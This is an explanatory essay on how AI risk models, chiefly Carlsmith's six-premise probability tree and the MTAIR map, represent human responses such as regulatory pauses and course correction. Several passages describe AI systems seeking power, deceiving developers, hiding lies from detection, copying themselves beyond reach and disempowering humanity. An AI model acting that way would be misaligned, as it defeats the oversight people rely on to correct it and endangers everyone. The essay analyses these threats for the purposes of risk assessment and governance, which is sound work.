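# How Formal Models of AI Risk Represent Human Decisions

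## What does it mean to put a human decision into a risk model?

Formal models of AI risk estimate how likely advanced AI systems are to cause a catastrophe. Modellers break the path to the catastrophe into steps and assign a probability to each. Some steps are technical, such as whether a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Others are human actions, such as a laboratory deploying a system it has doubts about or a government ordering a pause after a warning. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s. AI developers now face pressure to do the same, because the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for systemic risk modelling by "state of the art" methods from the makers of the most advanced systems. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on what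 those methods are. Modellers can therefore represent the human steps in different ways, and their choice can change the estimate.

One step in a risk model might involve an AI system already in use that misbehaves in a visible but containable way, and a regulator that receives the evidence and can order the developer to suspend the system.

The quickest way to model what happens next is with a fixed response probability, a single number r for the chance that the regulator pauses the system. Nothing else in the model can change r, so a clearer warning or a stronger law has no effect on it unless the modeller enters a new value.

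A chance node with inputs is also a forecast, but the forecast varies with other parts of the model. The modeller might make the probability of a pause depend on whether the evidence is strong or weak and on whether the regulator has emergency powers. The node then needs four probabilities, one for each combination.

A decision node lists a regulator's options (pause the system or let it run) and specifies what the regulator will know when it chooses. The modeller scores each possible outcome and calculates which option is best, rather than forecasting which one the regulator will choose.

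### Trees and networks

A fixed response probability usually sits in a probability tree. Genewein, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees*, describe the tree as a set of possible states of a process, joined by arrows that carry probabilities. One complete path from the root to a leaf is one way events could go, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. This is the chain rule:

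$$P(A_1,\dots,A_n)=P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

Write M for a misaligned system, W for a warning and C for catastrophe. The path on which the regulator sees a warning and fails to act then has probability

$$P(M)\times P(W\mid M)\times(1-r)\times P(C\mid M,W,\text{no pause})$$

Other routes to catastrophe, such as the one where no warning appears, are separate paths, and the total risk is the sum of the probabilities of all these routes. The number r must be the chance of a pause given that a misaligned system is running and has already produced a warning, which could be very different from the rate at which regulators pause products in general.

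Engineers more often start from the accident and reason backwards. A fault tree puts the unwanted outcome, or "top event", at the top and the combinations of failures that could produce it below, joined by logic gates. An AND gate requires all of its inputs to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one. If the inputs are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the inputs' probabilities, and the probability at an OR gate is one minus the product of their probabilities of not occurring. Human errors appear at the bottom of the tree, alongside component failures. An event tree runs forward from an initiating event through the successes and failures of safety systems and operators, so it is a probability tree. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of both methods to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

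*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for AI. The top event, catastrophe, requires both that a superintelligent system gains a decisive advantage over humanity and that its actions are unsafe. This kind of tree represents a regulator as another safety component that either works when needed or does not.

But components can fail together, and a plain fault tree represents this poorly. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter gives the example of a security system whose motion sensor and intrusion sensor share one power supply, so a power failure disables both. Similarly, if a regulator learns of problems only from the developer, anything that hides a fault from the developer's tests also keeps the regulator from acting. Analysts can add such shared causes to a fault tree, but Shachter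 finds them easier to represent in a Bayesian network.

A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are uncertain variables, joined by arrows that never form a loop. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents, and each node carries a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the tables together recovers the probability of any complete state of affairs:

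$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \text{parents of }x_i)$$

The only difference from the chain rule is in the conditions. In a tree each step may depend on everything before it, while in a network it depends on its parents alone. Suppose the pause has five yes-or-no variables: misalignment M, warning W, legal powers L, the regulator's response R and catastrophe C. One plausible network gives

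$$P(M,W,L,R,C)=P(M)\,P(W\mid M)\,P(L)\,P(R\mid W,L)\,P(C\mid M,R)$$

The tables need 12 numbers. An unrestricted distribution over the same five variables would need 31.

The model is simpler because the modeller left out some arrows, and each omission is a claim about the world. Here, the missing arrow from M to R means that if we already know about the warning and the legal powers, learning whether the system is actually misaligned wouldn't help us predict the regulator's response. That is reasonable if the regulator sees only the warning, but wrong if it has its own inspectors inside the laboratory.

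Such omissions can be expensive. Shachter recounts that the accepted model of contract bidding, published in 1956, implied that a bidder who knew its own bid could learn nothing about the contract's value from its rivals' bids. The error became known only in 1971, after oil companies had overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast.

### Decision nodes and how to solve them

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two more kinds of node, decision nodes and utility nodes. The network's uncertain variables are called chance nodes. A decision node contains options and has no probabilities. A utility node scores the outcomes so that the modeller can compare the options.

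An arrow's meaning depends on the node it points to. An arrow into a chance node shows a probabilistic dependence, and an arrow into a utility node shows something that affects the score. An arrow into a decision node shows what the decision-maker will have observed before choosing. Shachter warns against reading this last kind of arrow as showing what the decision "depends upon", because everything in the diagram matters for making a good decision, including quantities nobody can observe in time. If there are several decisions, analysts normally add a rule called no forgetting, which says that whoever makes a later choice still knows the earlier choices and everything known when they were made.

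The regulator's legal powers, L, affected the probability of a pause in the chance node, but in a decision node they limit the regulator's options. A regulator without emergency powers cannot choose "pause now".

Solving the diagram means finding the best policy, which is a rule that gives an option for each thing the chooser might know. A regulator that will have seen either a warning or no warning, and that can either pause or hold off, has four policies open to it: always pause, never pause, pause on a warning, and pause only in the absence of one. The best policy picks, for each state of information i, the option d with the highest expected utility:

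$$\delta^*(i)=\arg\max_{d}\sum_{x}P(x\mid i,d)\,U(x,d)$$

Here x ranges over the things the chooser cannot see, and U is the score. As a simple case, suppose a misaligned system that keeps running always does harm H, and a pause always prevents that harm but causes a loss c whether or not the system is misaligned. After a warning, the expected loss from not pausing is P(M | W) × H, so the regulator should pause whenever P(M | W) is greater than c/H. If H is a thousand times c, the regulator should pause when the probability of misalignment is above one in a thousand.

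The network does not contain P(M | W) directly. It stores the reverse, the chance of a warning given misalignment, because that is the natural direction in which to estimate it. Bayes' rule turns it round:

$$P(M\mid W)=\frac{P(W\mid M)\,P(M)}{P(W)}$$

When a model contains more than one decision, the analyst solves the last one first and works backward. Shachter uses the standard example of an oil prospector who must decide whether to pay for a seismic test and then whether to drill. The analyst first finds the best drilling choice for each possible test report, averaging over the unknown amount of oil. That rule then replaces the drilling decision. Only then can the analyst tell whether the test is worth its price, because a test has no value to a prospector who would drill whatever the report. A regulator that can commission an extra evaluation before deciding on a pause faces the same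 kind of problem. The value of information is the difference between the best expected utility with the report and without it. If the report is free, this value is never negative, because the chooser can always ignore the report.

Ronald Howard and James Matheson devised influence diagrams in the mid-1970s. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), they recall that the single diagram replaced awkward manipulations of separate trees. Analysts at first solved a diagram by unfolding it into a decision tree, which grows quickly as variables are added. Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) gave an algorithm that solves the diagram directly. The algorithm removes one node at a time, averaging at chance nodes and maximising at decision nodes, until only a single utility node remains.

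### Whose decision it is

Whether a pause is a decision node in a model depends on who the decision maker is. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter define a decision variable as one whose values are the actions that one person, the decision maker, can choose. Every other variable is a chance variable, including what other people do.

In one example, a doctor recommends a treatment to a patient. The recommendation is the doctor's decision, and whether the patient takes the treatment is a chance variable. The patient may be a complier, who does as the doctor advises, or a defier, who does the opposite. Other patients would take the treatment whatever the doctor advised, or would never take it. A regulator's order to a developer to suspend a system can be modeled in much the same way. The order is the regulator's decision, whether the developer complies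 is a chance variable, and some developers would have withdrawn the system without an order.

The same choice can therefore be a decision node in one analysis and a chance node in another. Shachter draws a medical screening programme twice. Treatment is a decision node when the analysis is for the patient, but a chance node when it is for the health provider considering whether to offer the test, because someone else will choose the treatment. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) similarly starts with two bidders and turns the rival's decision node into a chance node when the analysis takes one bidder's side. By this rule, the pause is a decision node in a study that advises the regulator. It is normally a chance node in a study for a laboratory or a charitable funder, or in a published forecast of AI risk, although some theorists dispute whether choices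 should be given probabilities at all.

The two kinds of node are also judged by different standards. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, distinguish a descriptive perspective, which concerns how people actually think and behave, from a prescriptive one, which aims to help them decide better. Descriptive models are judged by whether their predictions match people's choices. A chance node for the regulator is descriptive, so a record of regulators' past behaviour counts as evidence for or against it. A solved decision node is prescriptive. It gives the option the regulator should take, given the model's probabilities and scores, so a regulator that does something else does not refute it.

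Confusing advice with a forecast causes problems either way. If a modeller solves the decision node and treats the result as a forecast, they assume that the regulator weighs the evidence correctly and always acts on it, so the estimated risk will probably be too low. A regulator that asks for advice on whether to pause, meanwhile, gains little from being told the probability that it will.

Even if the analyst assumes that the other party reasons well, the model still treats that party's choice as an uncertain event rather than a decision node. In adversarial risk analysis, a method for making decisions against intelligent opponents, the analyst can assume that the opponent maximises its own expected utility. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that the analyst is still unsure of the opponent's aims and beliefs, so the calculation produces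 a probability distribution over the opponent's actions. The party the analyst advises then maximises its own expected utility against that distribution.

### Seeing a pause and imposing one

Someone who cannot order a pause, such as a funder deciding whether to campaign for stronger regulators, may still need to know what a pause would achieve. Comparing the risk in cases where regulators paused with the risk in cases where they did not gives the wrong answer, because regulators pause systems that look dangerous.

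In the five-variable network, learning that a pause happened makes an earlier warning more likely, and the warning in turn makes misalignment more likely. So the risk after an observed pause averages over a worse population of systems:

$$P(C\mid \text{pause})=\sum_m P(C\mid m,\text{pause})\,P(m\mid\text{pause})$$

An intervention sets the variable from outside. Following the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, analysts write it with "do":

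$$P(C\mid do(\text{pause}))=\sum_m P(C\mid m,\text{pause})\,P(m)$$

The last term is now the ordinary probability of misalignment, because forcing a pause provides no evidence about the system. On the graph, the analyst deletes every arrow into the pause node and fixes the node's value. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) explains that such arrows are deleted because a variable's former causes no longer influence it after an intervention. The same contrast holds in a probability tree. Genewein and colleagues point out that conditioning on an event revises beliefs about what came before and after it, while intervening changes only what comes after.

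The second formula is valid only if the arrows run from cause to effect, but a Bayesian network can fit its data perfectly even when they don't. Shachter shows this with two networks describing a fuel tank, its gauge and a mission that needs a full tank. In one, an arrow runs from tank to gauge, and in the other it runs from gauge to tank. No amount of passive observation can distinguish the two.

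Suppose the tank is full half the time and the gauge is right nine times in ten. A driver who sees the needle at "full" should put the chance of a full tank at 90%, but one who bends the needle to "full" should leave it at 50%. The network with the arrow from tank to gauge gives both answers. The network with the arrow from gauge to tank gives 90% in both cases. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) makes the general point that data can confirm the independences in an ordinary network, but the factorisation may still fail once somebody takes control of a variable.

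In Shachter's test for a causal network, the modeller picks an uncertain variable, imagines that the decision maker could control it completely, removes its incoming arrows and changes it from a chance node to a decision node. The network is causal if this produces a valid influence diagram for every uncertain variable. A modeller who has built a causal network can therefore keep the regulator as a chance node for forecasting and still ask what an imposed pause would do.

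The answer also assumes that whatever brings about the pause affects the outcome only through the pause. Heckerman and Shachter imagine a doctor who pays patients to take their treatment. A small payment affects their health only by getting them to take it, but a large one may also buy them better care, and their recovery then no longer reflects the treatment alone. Similarly, if a government secures a pause by threatening to seize a laboratory's computers, the threat may also change how openly the laboratory reports its next warning. A calculation that simply sets the pause node to "yes" leaves out that effect.

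## How does Carlsmith's probability tree count the human response?

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while working for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. He estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He used the simplest kind of probability tree, a single path of six steps.

Carlsmith's estimate concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Each step below is conditional on the ones before it, and each probability is his own degree of belief in April 2021.

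| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
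| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically cuts the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to above 10%, but he did not publish new credences for the six premises. Readers therefore cannot tell whether he had become more pessimistic about the technology or about the people handling it. His earlier estimate was also imprecise. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

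### The choices inside the premises

None of the six premises describes a human choice outright, but premises 3, 4 and 5 all depend on what people do.

Premise 3 involves human decisions as well as engineering, because it requires a flawed system to be attractive to deploy, and that depends on who is deciding. Carlsmith imagines decision-makers at a laboratory, company or government who have a system that will seek power if they release it. They can deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. Their choice depends on how likely they think the system is to be safe, and on the benefits and drawbacks they take into account. Better testing tools make their beliefs about safety more accurate, while a system that behaves well only during tests makes them less accurate. Profit, prestige and fear of a competitor encourage release, while liability, reputational damage and the danger to themselves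 and their families discourage it.

Carlsmith combines these factors into an expected value for deploying the system and compares it with the alternatives. An analyst advising the laboratory could fairly easily turn this sketch into a decision node, and an outside forecaster could turn it into a chance node with inputs. Carlsmith instead uses the discussion to help settle on 40% for premise 3, because regulation, liability and public backlash would make doubtful systems less attractive, and ordinary testing would expose many of them.

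Carlsmith gave premise 4 a probability of 65% largely because he expected that, if dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, the less responsible developers would use them first and pressure the rest to follow so as not to fall behind. He was also pessimistic about international coordination.

The other 35% also depends on people. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots, visible but containable failures that give evidence of misalignment, before any failure on the trillion-dollar scale. Premise 4 can then be true only if people responded inadequately to those warnings. So a regulator that pauses a system after an early warning affects premise 4, and may prevent the situation premise 5 describes.

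Premise 5 is that the damage, having already passed $1 trillion (which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas), grows into the disempowerment of everyone. He gives this a 40% probability and explains it in only a few sentences. He sees a very big difference between the two outcomes, especially if AI capabilities grow slowly. But he also thinks a world that has let things go so far is in a dire position, and he considers it possible, but far from certain, that it "gets its act together at that point".

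The remaining 60% is only roughly a fixed response probability, the chance that humans correct the problem in time. Premise 5 is also false if power-seeking fails because the systems are not capable enough or because several misaligned systems get in each other's way, or if humans end up sharing power with systems they cannot dislodge. Someone who thinks AI systems will be weak and someone who thinks governments will be competent can therefore give the premise the same probability.

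### What lies behind the 40%

Carlsmith devotes a chapter to correction, which he defines as people noticing misaligned behaviour and stopping the system from getting or keeping power. Some corrections would be easy, such as shutting down a system after a laboratory notices that it has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. Others could be very hard, such as stopping a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

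Carlsmith takes the case for correction seriously. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, governments might adopt new regulations and international agreements, and developers might change their safety standards. A frightening enough failure could lead to globally coordinated bans that would be impossible in calmer times. He points out that accidents contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have avoided human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. People trying to correct the problem would also have AI tools.

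Carlsmith doubts that warning shots would be enough, because people can recognise a problem and still fail to solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies that they can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which behaviour will get them caught. Warning shots could then become rarer while the underlying problem remained, and developers could wrongly conclude that they had solved it. Some developers might also continue even after everyone had understood the danger, because they accept more risk or think there is less of it.

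Competition makes all of this worse. If safe systems cost more or do less, cautious developers fall behind reckless ones unless something forces both to meet the same standard. Fast progress does too, because institutions have less time to learn from one failure before the next.

Climate change is Carlsmith's main example of warnings that were not enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still growing when he wrote. He concedes that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. One of the reviewers recruited by Open Philanthropy, an anonymous software engineer, thought the comparison misleading because far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems.

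That is a good objection, but it is hard to apply because the number of developers capable of building a dangerous system is not a variable in the calculation. A reader who thinks Carlsmith overestimated it has to guess how far to lower premise 4, then guess again for premise 5. The same is true of every other mechanism in the chapter. Carlsmith took into account whether a warning arrives, whether a regulator can order a recall, whether a treaty exists and how fast capabilities are growing when he judged the premises, but none of these is a separate variable.

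With the other five premises held at their 2021 values, the calculation reduces to

$$P(\text{catastrophe})\approx 0.128\times p_5$$

where $p_5$ is the credence on premise 5. Cutting $p_5$ from 40% to 20% cuts the total from 5.1% to 2.6%. But halving any of the other premises would do the same, because the total is a product. The formula is no help in finding out what would halve premise 5, or whether that would be easier than halving premise 3.

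Suppose a funder is choosing between campaigning for stronger inspection powers and campaigning for an international treaty. It would have to estimate the effect of each on premise 5 by some other method, and the tree would then only multiply those estimates by the probabilities of the other premises. The funder would also have to adjust the probability of premise 4, which the same reforms would probably lower.

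Carlsmith also gives a shorter, three-premise version of the argument as a partial check on the biases of multi-step estimates. He assigns a 20% probability to the last premise, that deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. This one number covers the response to early warnings, later attempts at correction and the judgement that the outcome is a catastrophe. The overall probability is still about 5%.

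### How far the forecasters disagreed

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews of the argument, and the reviewers who gave a figure for premise 5 disagreed widely. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 95%. He thought that much of the optimism about AI depended on warning shots, that there were many ways suitable ones could fail to occur, and that civilisation would respond badly even if they came. Leopold Aschenbrenner put it at 20%. He expected correction to be fairly easy, with help from other AI systems, cybersecurity and control over computing power, unless capabilities exploded or many systems sustained a coordinated deception for a long time. The philosopher David Thorstad doubted that disempowerment would ever be permanent and gave 0.5%.

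Eli Lifland, another forecaster, gave 80% in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and his six probabilities multiply to 30%. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave 64%. He thought the discussion of deployment relied too much on rational cost-benefit reasoning and too little on people's biases, and he wanted warning shots treated as a separate variable.

The company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. In September 2022, 21 of them answered separately, and their estimates for premise 5 ranged from roughly zero to 70%, with a median of 13.5%. They then discussed the questions as a team, other superforecasters joined in, and by May 2023 the median had fallen to 5%.

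| Forecaster | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 25% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |

The last column is the product of the other two, the chance of going from tempting but dangerous systems to the disempowerment of humanity. It reflects the anonymous engineer's optimism that warning shots and feedback would prevent high-impact failures, which the engineer expressed as 10% on premise 4. The engineer's 90% on premise 5 looks deeply pessimistic about human institutions on its own, but it is consistent with that optimism, because safeguards that have already failed to stop $1 trillion of damage may well go on failing. Premise 5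 alone is therefore a poor measure of what someone thinks about the human response, since people who agree about institutions can express their optimism in different premises.

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that APS systems would be possible, wanted and hard to make safe, and gave these first three premises 80%, 90% and 58%. But they gave only 5%, compared with his 40%, to the premise about what happens after a disaster has begun. Replacing his 40% with their 5%, and changing nothing else, reduces his total from 5.1% to 0.6%. Kokotajlo's 95% raises it to 12%. This one number can therefore change the total by a factor of 19, and the tree doesn't show which beliefs about governments, companies or AI systems account for the difference.

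### Adding uncertainty to the numbers

In 2023, members of Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), a project that mapped the disputed claims about AI catastrophe as a network, rebuilt the tree in the modelling program Analytica. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the result. Users can enter their own estimates with sliders, compare them with the reviewers' estimates, and add more general reasons for trusting or doubting such arguments.

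The article's seven conditions for catastrophe make the human part explicit. One is that "the human response" to a disaster caused by misaligned systems will be insufficient to prevent a complete takeover. Another is that somebody builds and deploys such systems despite the difficulty of making them safe. Although the article lists seven conditions, the calculation still multiplies six estimates. Analytica calls its graphs influence diagrams, but this part of the model is still a probability tree, with an improved interface.

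The main change is that each estimate can be a range. The modellers treated the reviewers' answers to each question as a sample of possible opinions and fitted a logit-normal distribution to them. This is a bell curve over the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The program then draws a value for each of the six premises, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. In one version of the result, half of the simulated probabilities of catastrophe are below 1% and a tenth are above 15%.

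Starting from Carlsmith's own credences, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75% as the uncertainty around each premise grows. This is odd because it seems to imply that knowing less makes the world safer. The pseudonymous writer Froolow had already added uncertainty to the same six credences and found that the estimated risk fell.

An example with two premises shows how the median can fall below the mean. If each premise has a probability of 50%, the product is 25%. If each is instead equally likely to be 20% or 80%, independently of the other, the four equally likely products are 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%. Their median is 16%, but their mean is still 25%. One low value is enough to make a product small, so most of the products are small, but the few with only high values raise the mean. With six premises, the gap between median and mean is proportionally wider.

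The mean stays where it is because, for any two uncertain quantities,

$$E[xy]=E[x]\,E[y]+\operatorname{cov}(x,y)$$

and the model treats its inputs as independent, which makes the covariance zero. In the Analytica version the mean does slip a little, because the modellers hold the median of each premise constant as they widen the distributions, and this shifts the means slightly.

Decisions should be based on the mean probability. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 4% or 64% should act as if it were 34%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* therefore treats the apparent drop in risk as an illusion. It contrasts this with a similar calculation about extraterrestrial life, which estimates the probability that the number of other civilisations in the galaxy is below one. That probability depends on the lower tail of a distribution, so adding uncertainty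 does change it.

The assumption of independence is the weaker part of the argument. The modellers say that the covariances are probably not zero, but they don't estimate them. If the two premises in the small example always came out high or low together, the only possible products would be 4% and 64%, and the mean would rise from 25% to 34%. The reviewers' answers give some reason to expect a positive correlation between premises 4 and 5, since Kokotajlo and Lifland gave both high numbers and the superforecasters gave both low numbers, though the anonymous engineer is an exception.

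Using a range of values also does not give the human response any inputs. The width of the distribution for premise 5 shows how much the reviewers disagreed. If the program draws 80% on one run and 20% on the next, the difference does not come from a new law or warning. A user can learn from the model how uncertain the experts are about correction, but not what would make correction more likely.

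### What has to go right, or wrong

In Carlsmith's tree, catastrophe is conjunctive, meaning that it occurs only if several things all happen. Some of his critics think instead that disaster is the default and that humanity escapes it only if several things go right.

Carlsmith restated each premise as its opposite, for example giving a 60% chance that power-seeking does not scale to full disempowerment. The total stayed the same, as it must when every estimate is a single number. This does not answer the critics, who want different events in the tree. When the estimates are uncertain, the choice of events also affects whether the median risk is above or below the mean. Suppose survival requires two independent things, each equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 80%. The median chance of survival is then 16%, so the median risk is 84%, while the mean risk is 75%.

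Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the clearest advocate of this view. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he gives the three premises of the shorter argument 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to a 77% chance of catastrophe. He says most of the remaining hope comes from the possibility that there is more time than he expects. He differs most from Carlsmith on the last premise, which covers everything from deployment to catastrophe and which Carlsmith put at 20%.

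Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI system that does not care about people has many destructive options, any one of which would be enough. Humanity has the more delicate task of using some AI system to prevent every other system from destroying the world, and then leaving control with a process that can be trusted to make the future go well. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* adds that many groups are working on the technology and that, on this view, a mistake by any one of them could be fatal. Soares also expects a poor response to warning shots, because he thinks there is only a narrow range of capability in which a failure does great harm and people can still correct it.

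Lifland makes a milder version of the complaint. He compares the problem to a board game in which good players think about "win conditions", positions from which they are fairly sure of winning. For AI, one such position might be an agreement among the major developers to slow down, with safe AI systems monitoring for dangerous ones and a lot of alignment research under way. He argues that the original tree leads readers to ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that could. Readers who ask the second question are much less likely to overlook the number of developers.

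Carlsmith replied that forecasting a good future is too broad a task, because it brings in human misuse of AI, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that a state in which no one deploys such systems is important and that he could have emphasized it more. Lifland answered that a forecaster can leave out the unrelated risks and still needs to know which states would be stable. Lifland seems right about that, and his example of a win condition consists largely of institutional choices that the six premises do not mention.

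The MTAIR members trace the dispute to an assumption about how people respond. If civilisation "tends to respond in fixed ways" because of its internal incentives, they write, it is natural to expect a default path to disaster unless something specific intervenes. If many responses are possible and nobody knows which will emerge, requiring a whole list of conditions for survival seems too demanding. Humanity might muddle through, as it has before, without a plan anyone could have written in advance. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* does not choose between these views and suggests modelling both.

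It also describes sleepwalk bias, which would push estimates of risk too high. A warning often takes the form "this will happen unless someone acts". People who treat the warning as a forecast leave out the action, and so underestimate how hard others will work to avoid the disaster. The MTAIR members cite the Cold War rivals, who avoided nuclear war despite being bitterly opposed. The superforecasters could have given premise 5 a low probability because they allowed for this kind of response. Sleepwalk bias is a reason to check whether a forecast has left out countermeasures, but it does not show that the countermeasures will work.

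According to notes posted beneath the article, participants in a later workshop on the model found that premise 4 covers worlds in which developers are already using safe APS systems for defence, worlds in which warning shots have brought a strong response without such systems, and worlds in which a misaligned system improves too quickly for anyone to respond. To produce one number, a forecaster has to estimate the chance of large-scale damage in each of these worlds and weight it by how likely that world is. The participants also complained that the model did not make clear how detecting misalignment would change the decision to deploy.

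## How does the MTAIR map represent correction and governance?

Before the MTAIR members rebuilt Carlsmith's tree, they drew a much larger map of the debate about AI catastrophe. The map has separate nodes for several human actions that Carlsmith's premises combine, such as repairing a misbehaving system or preventing one company from becoming too powerful. But most of the inputs to those nodes are technical, so the map does little to explain why a government or a laboratory would act.

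The MTAIR map extends a diagram from *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019). The diagram presents disputed claims as questions, such as whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly, and has arrows from the answers to problems, scenarios and research approaches. One approach is to use feedback to correct course as AI develops. A sudden jump weakens the case for this approach because people would have less time to react. Gradual progress gives them more time, but Cottier and Shah point out that at each step the economic incentives to use AI may outweigh the problems, until people rely on a system that could collapse or drift away from their values.

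A reader replied that the diagram left out non-technical claims, such as the claim that AI researchers will be cautious and competent by default. One of the authors agreed that this claim was disputed and that it would be good to expand the diagram to cover such claims. Another reader noticed that no arrow ran from better AI tools to correction, though better tools would presumably make correction easier.

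The MTAIR members published their expanded map in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), a sequence of eight posts that began in July, and then in a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). They planned the work in two parts. The first, which the 2021 posts contain, was a qualitative map of the main hypotheses and how they bear on one another. The second was a quantitative model. Users would enter their own probabilities or those of experts, and the model would calculate the chance of each catastrophe. A funder could then check, for instance, whether a research strategy looks better or worse if computer hardware improves quickly. The numerical model that followed in 2023 assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's premises rather than to the hypotheses in this map.

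### Correcting course

The map concerns high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that humans do. It becomes misaligned in the map only if three things happen: somebody builds it (H), people cannot correct its course afterwards (not K), and nobody has found a way to align it beforehand (not A). In the notation of a probability tree,

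$$P(\text{misaligned})=P(H)\,P(\text{not }K\mid H)\,P(\text{not }A\mid H,\text{not }K)$$

Governments could in principle affect the first term by agreeing never to build such machines. The MTAIR members acknowledge that their model does not include this possibility.

The second term comes from a module called "Correct course as we go", which has two routes to success. In the first, people intervene to fix a misbehaving system. If the system is corrigible, meaning it accepts correction, the members expect that people can deal with dangerous behaviour as it arises. If it is not, success depends on whether people notice the behaviour and how much time they have. A system that deceives its developers or seeks influence is harder to catch, and fast progress leaves less time to catch it. In the second, AI systems close to human level make faster progress on safety than on capabilities. The members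 think this is more likely if those systems imitate or emulate humans, or if researchers reach a point where AI can do the remaining safety work.

The module covers part of the problem facing a regulator that must decide on a pause, namely that a deceptive system would produce less evidence. But it has no input for who receives the evidence. For example, a laboratory's engineers might notice misbehaviour that their managers then conceal, leaving it uncorrected. The module also has no input for the legal power to suspend a system, the profit the developer would lose, or a competitor that would carry on. A user who thinks these factors matter has to adjust the overall chance of correction by hand, as readers of Carlsmith have to adjust premise 5.

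### Research and the response to a warning

In the MTAIR map, correction depends partly on the success of safety research agendas that aim to make AI corrigible, and alignment beforehand depends partly on the success of those that aim to align a system on the first attempt.

The most detailed example is iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to train capable AI under the supervision of people assisted by earlier AI systems. In the map, it succeeds only if researchers finish in time, the method can compete with less safe ones, and its training objective rewards the right behaviour. The method can compete only if training is not too expensive, the resulting system performs well enough in use, and the approach works at any level of capability.

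Whether researchers finish in time depends on investment, chance and a node called "Extra time". This last node represents the possibility that people recognise a "fire alarm" for advanced AI and speed up safety research, through new insight or more money. If the research would take $T_R$ years without an alarm, the alarm saves $E$ years, and advanced AI arrives after $T_H$ years, the research finishes in time when

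$$T_R-E<T_H$$

Suppose the research needs twelve years and advanced AI is eleven years away. An alarm that saves two years is enough.

The map includes a narrow human response to a warning. The quantity E combines whether an alarm occurs, whether anyone recognises it and how generously funders respond, but the project's members describe nothing that would make an alarm, its recognition or generous funding more likely. The response also works only by speeding up safety research. A regulator that paused development would instead increase $T_H$, an effect the members don't describe.

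### Governing systems and the leading project

In the MTAIR map, a misaligned system leads to catastrophe only if other conditions are also met. One set of paths requires the leading AI project to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough to neutralise any opposition. The project could be a team in a company, a state laboratory, a military or a rogue group. It can gain the advantage only if "governing systems" do not prevent it.

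Governing systems include governments, institutions, laws, norms, AI systems and rival AI projects. The same policy could strengthen some of these and weaken others. For example, licensing only one company to build advanced AI might make that company easier for the government to supervise, but it would also remove rivals that could have held the company back. A single node for governing systems can represent only the net effect.

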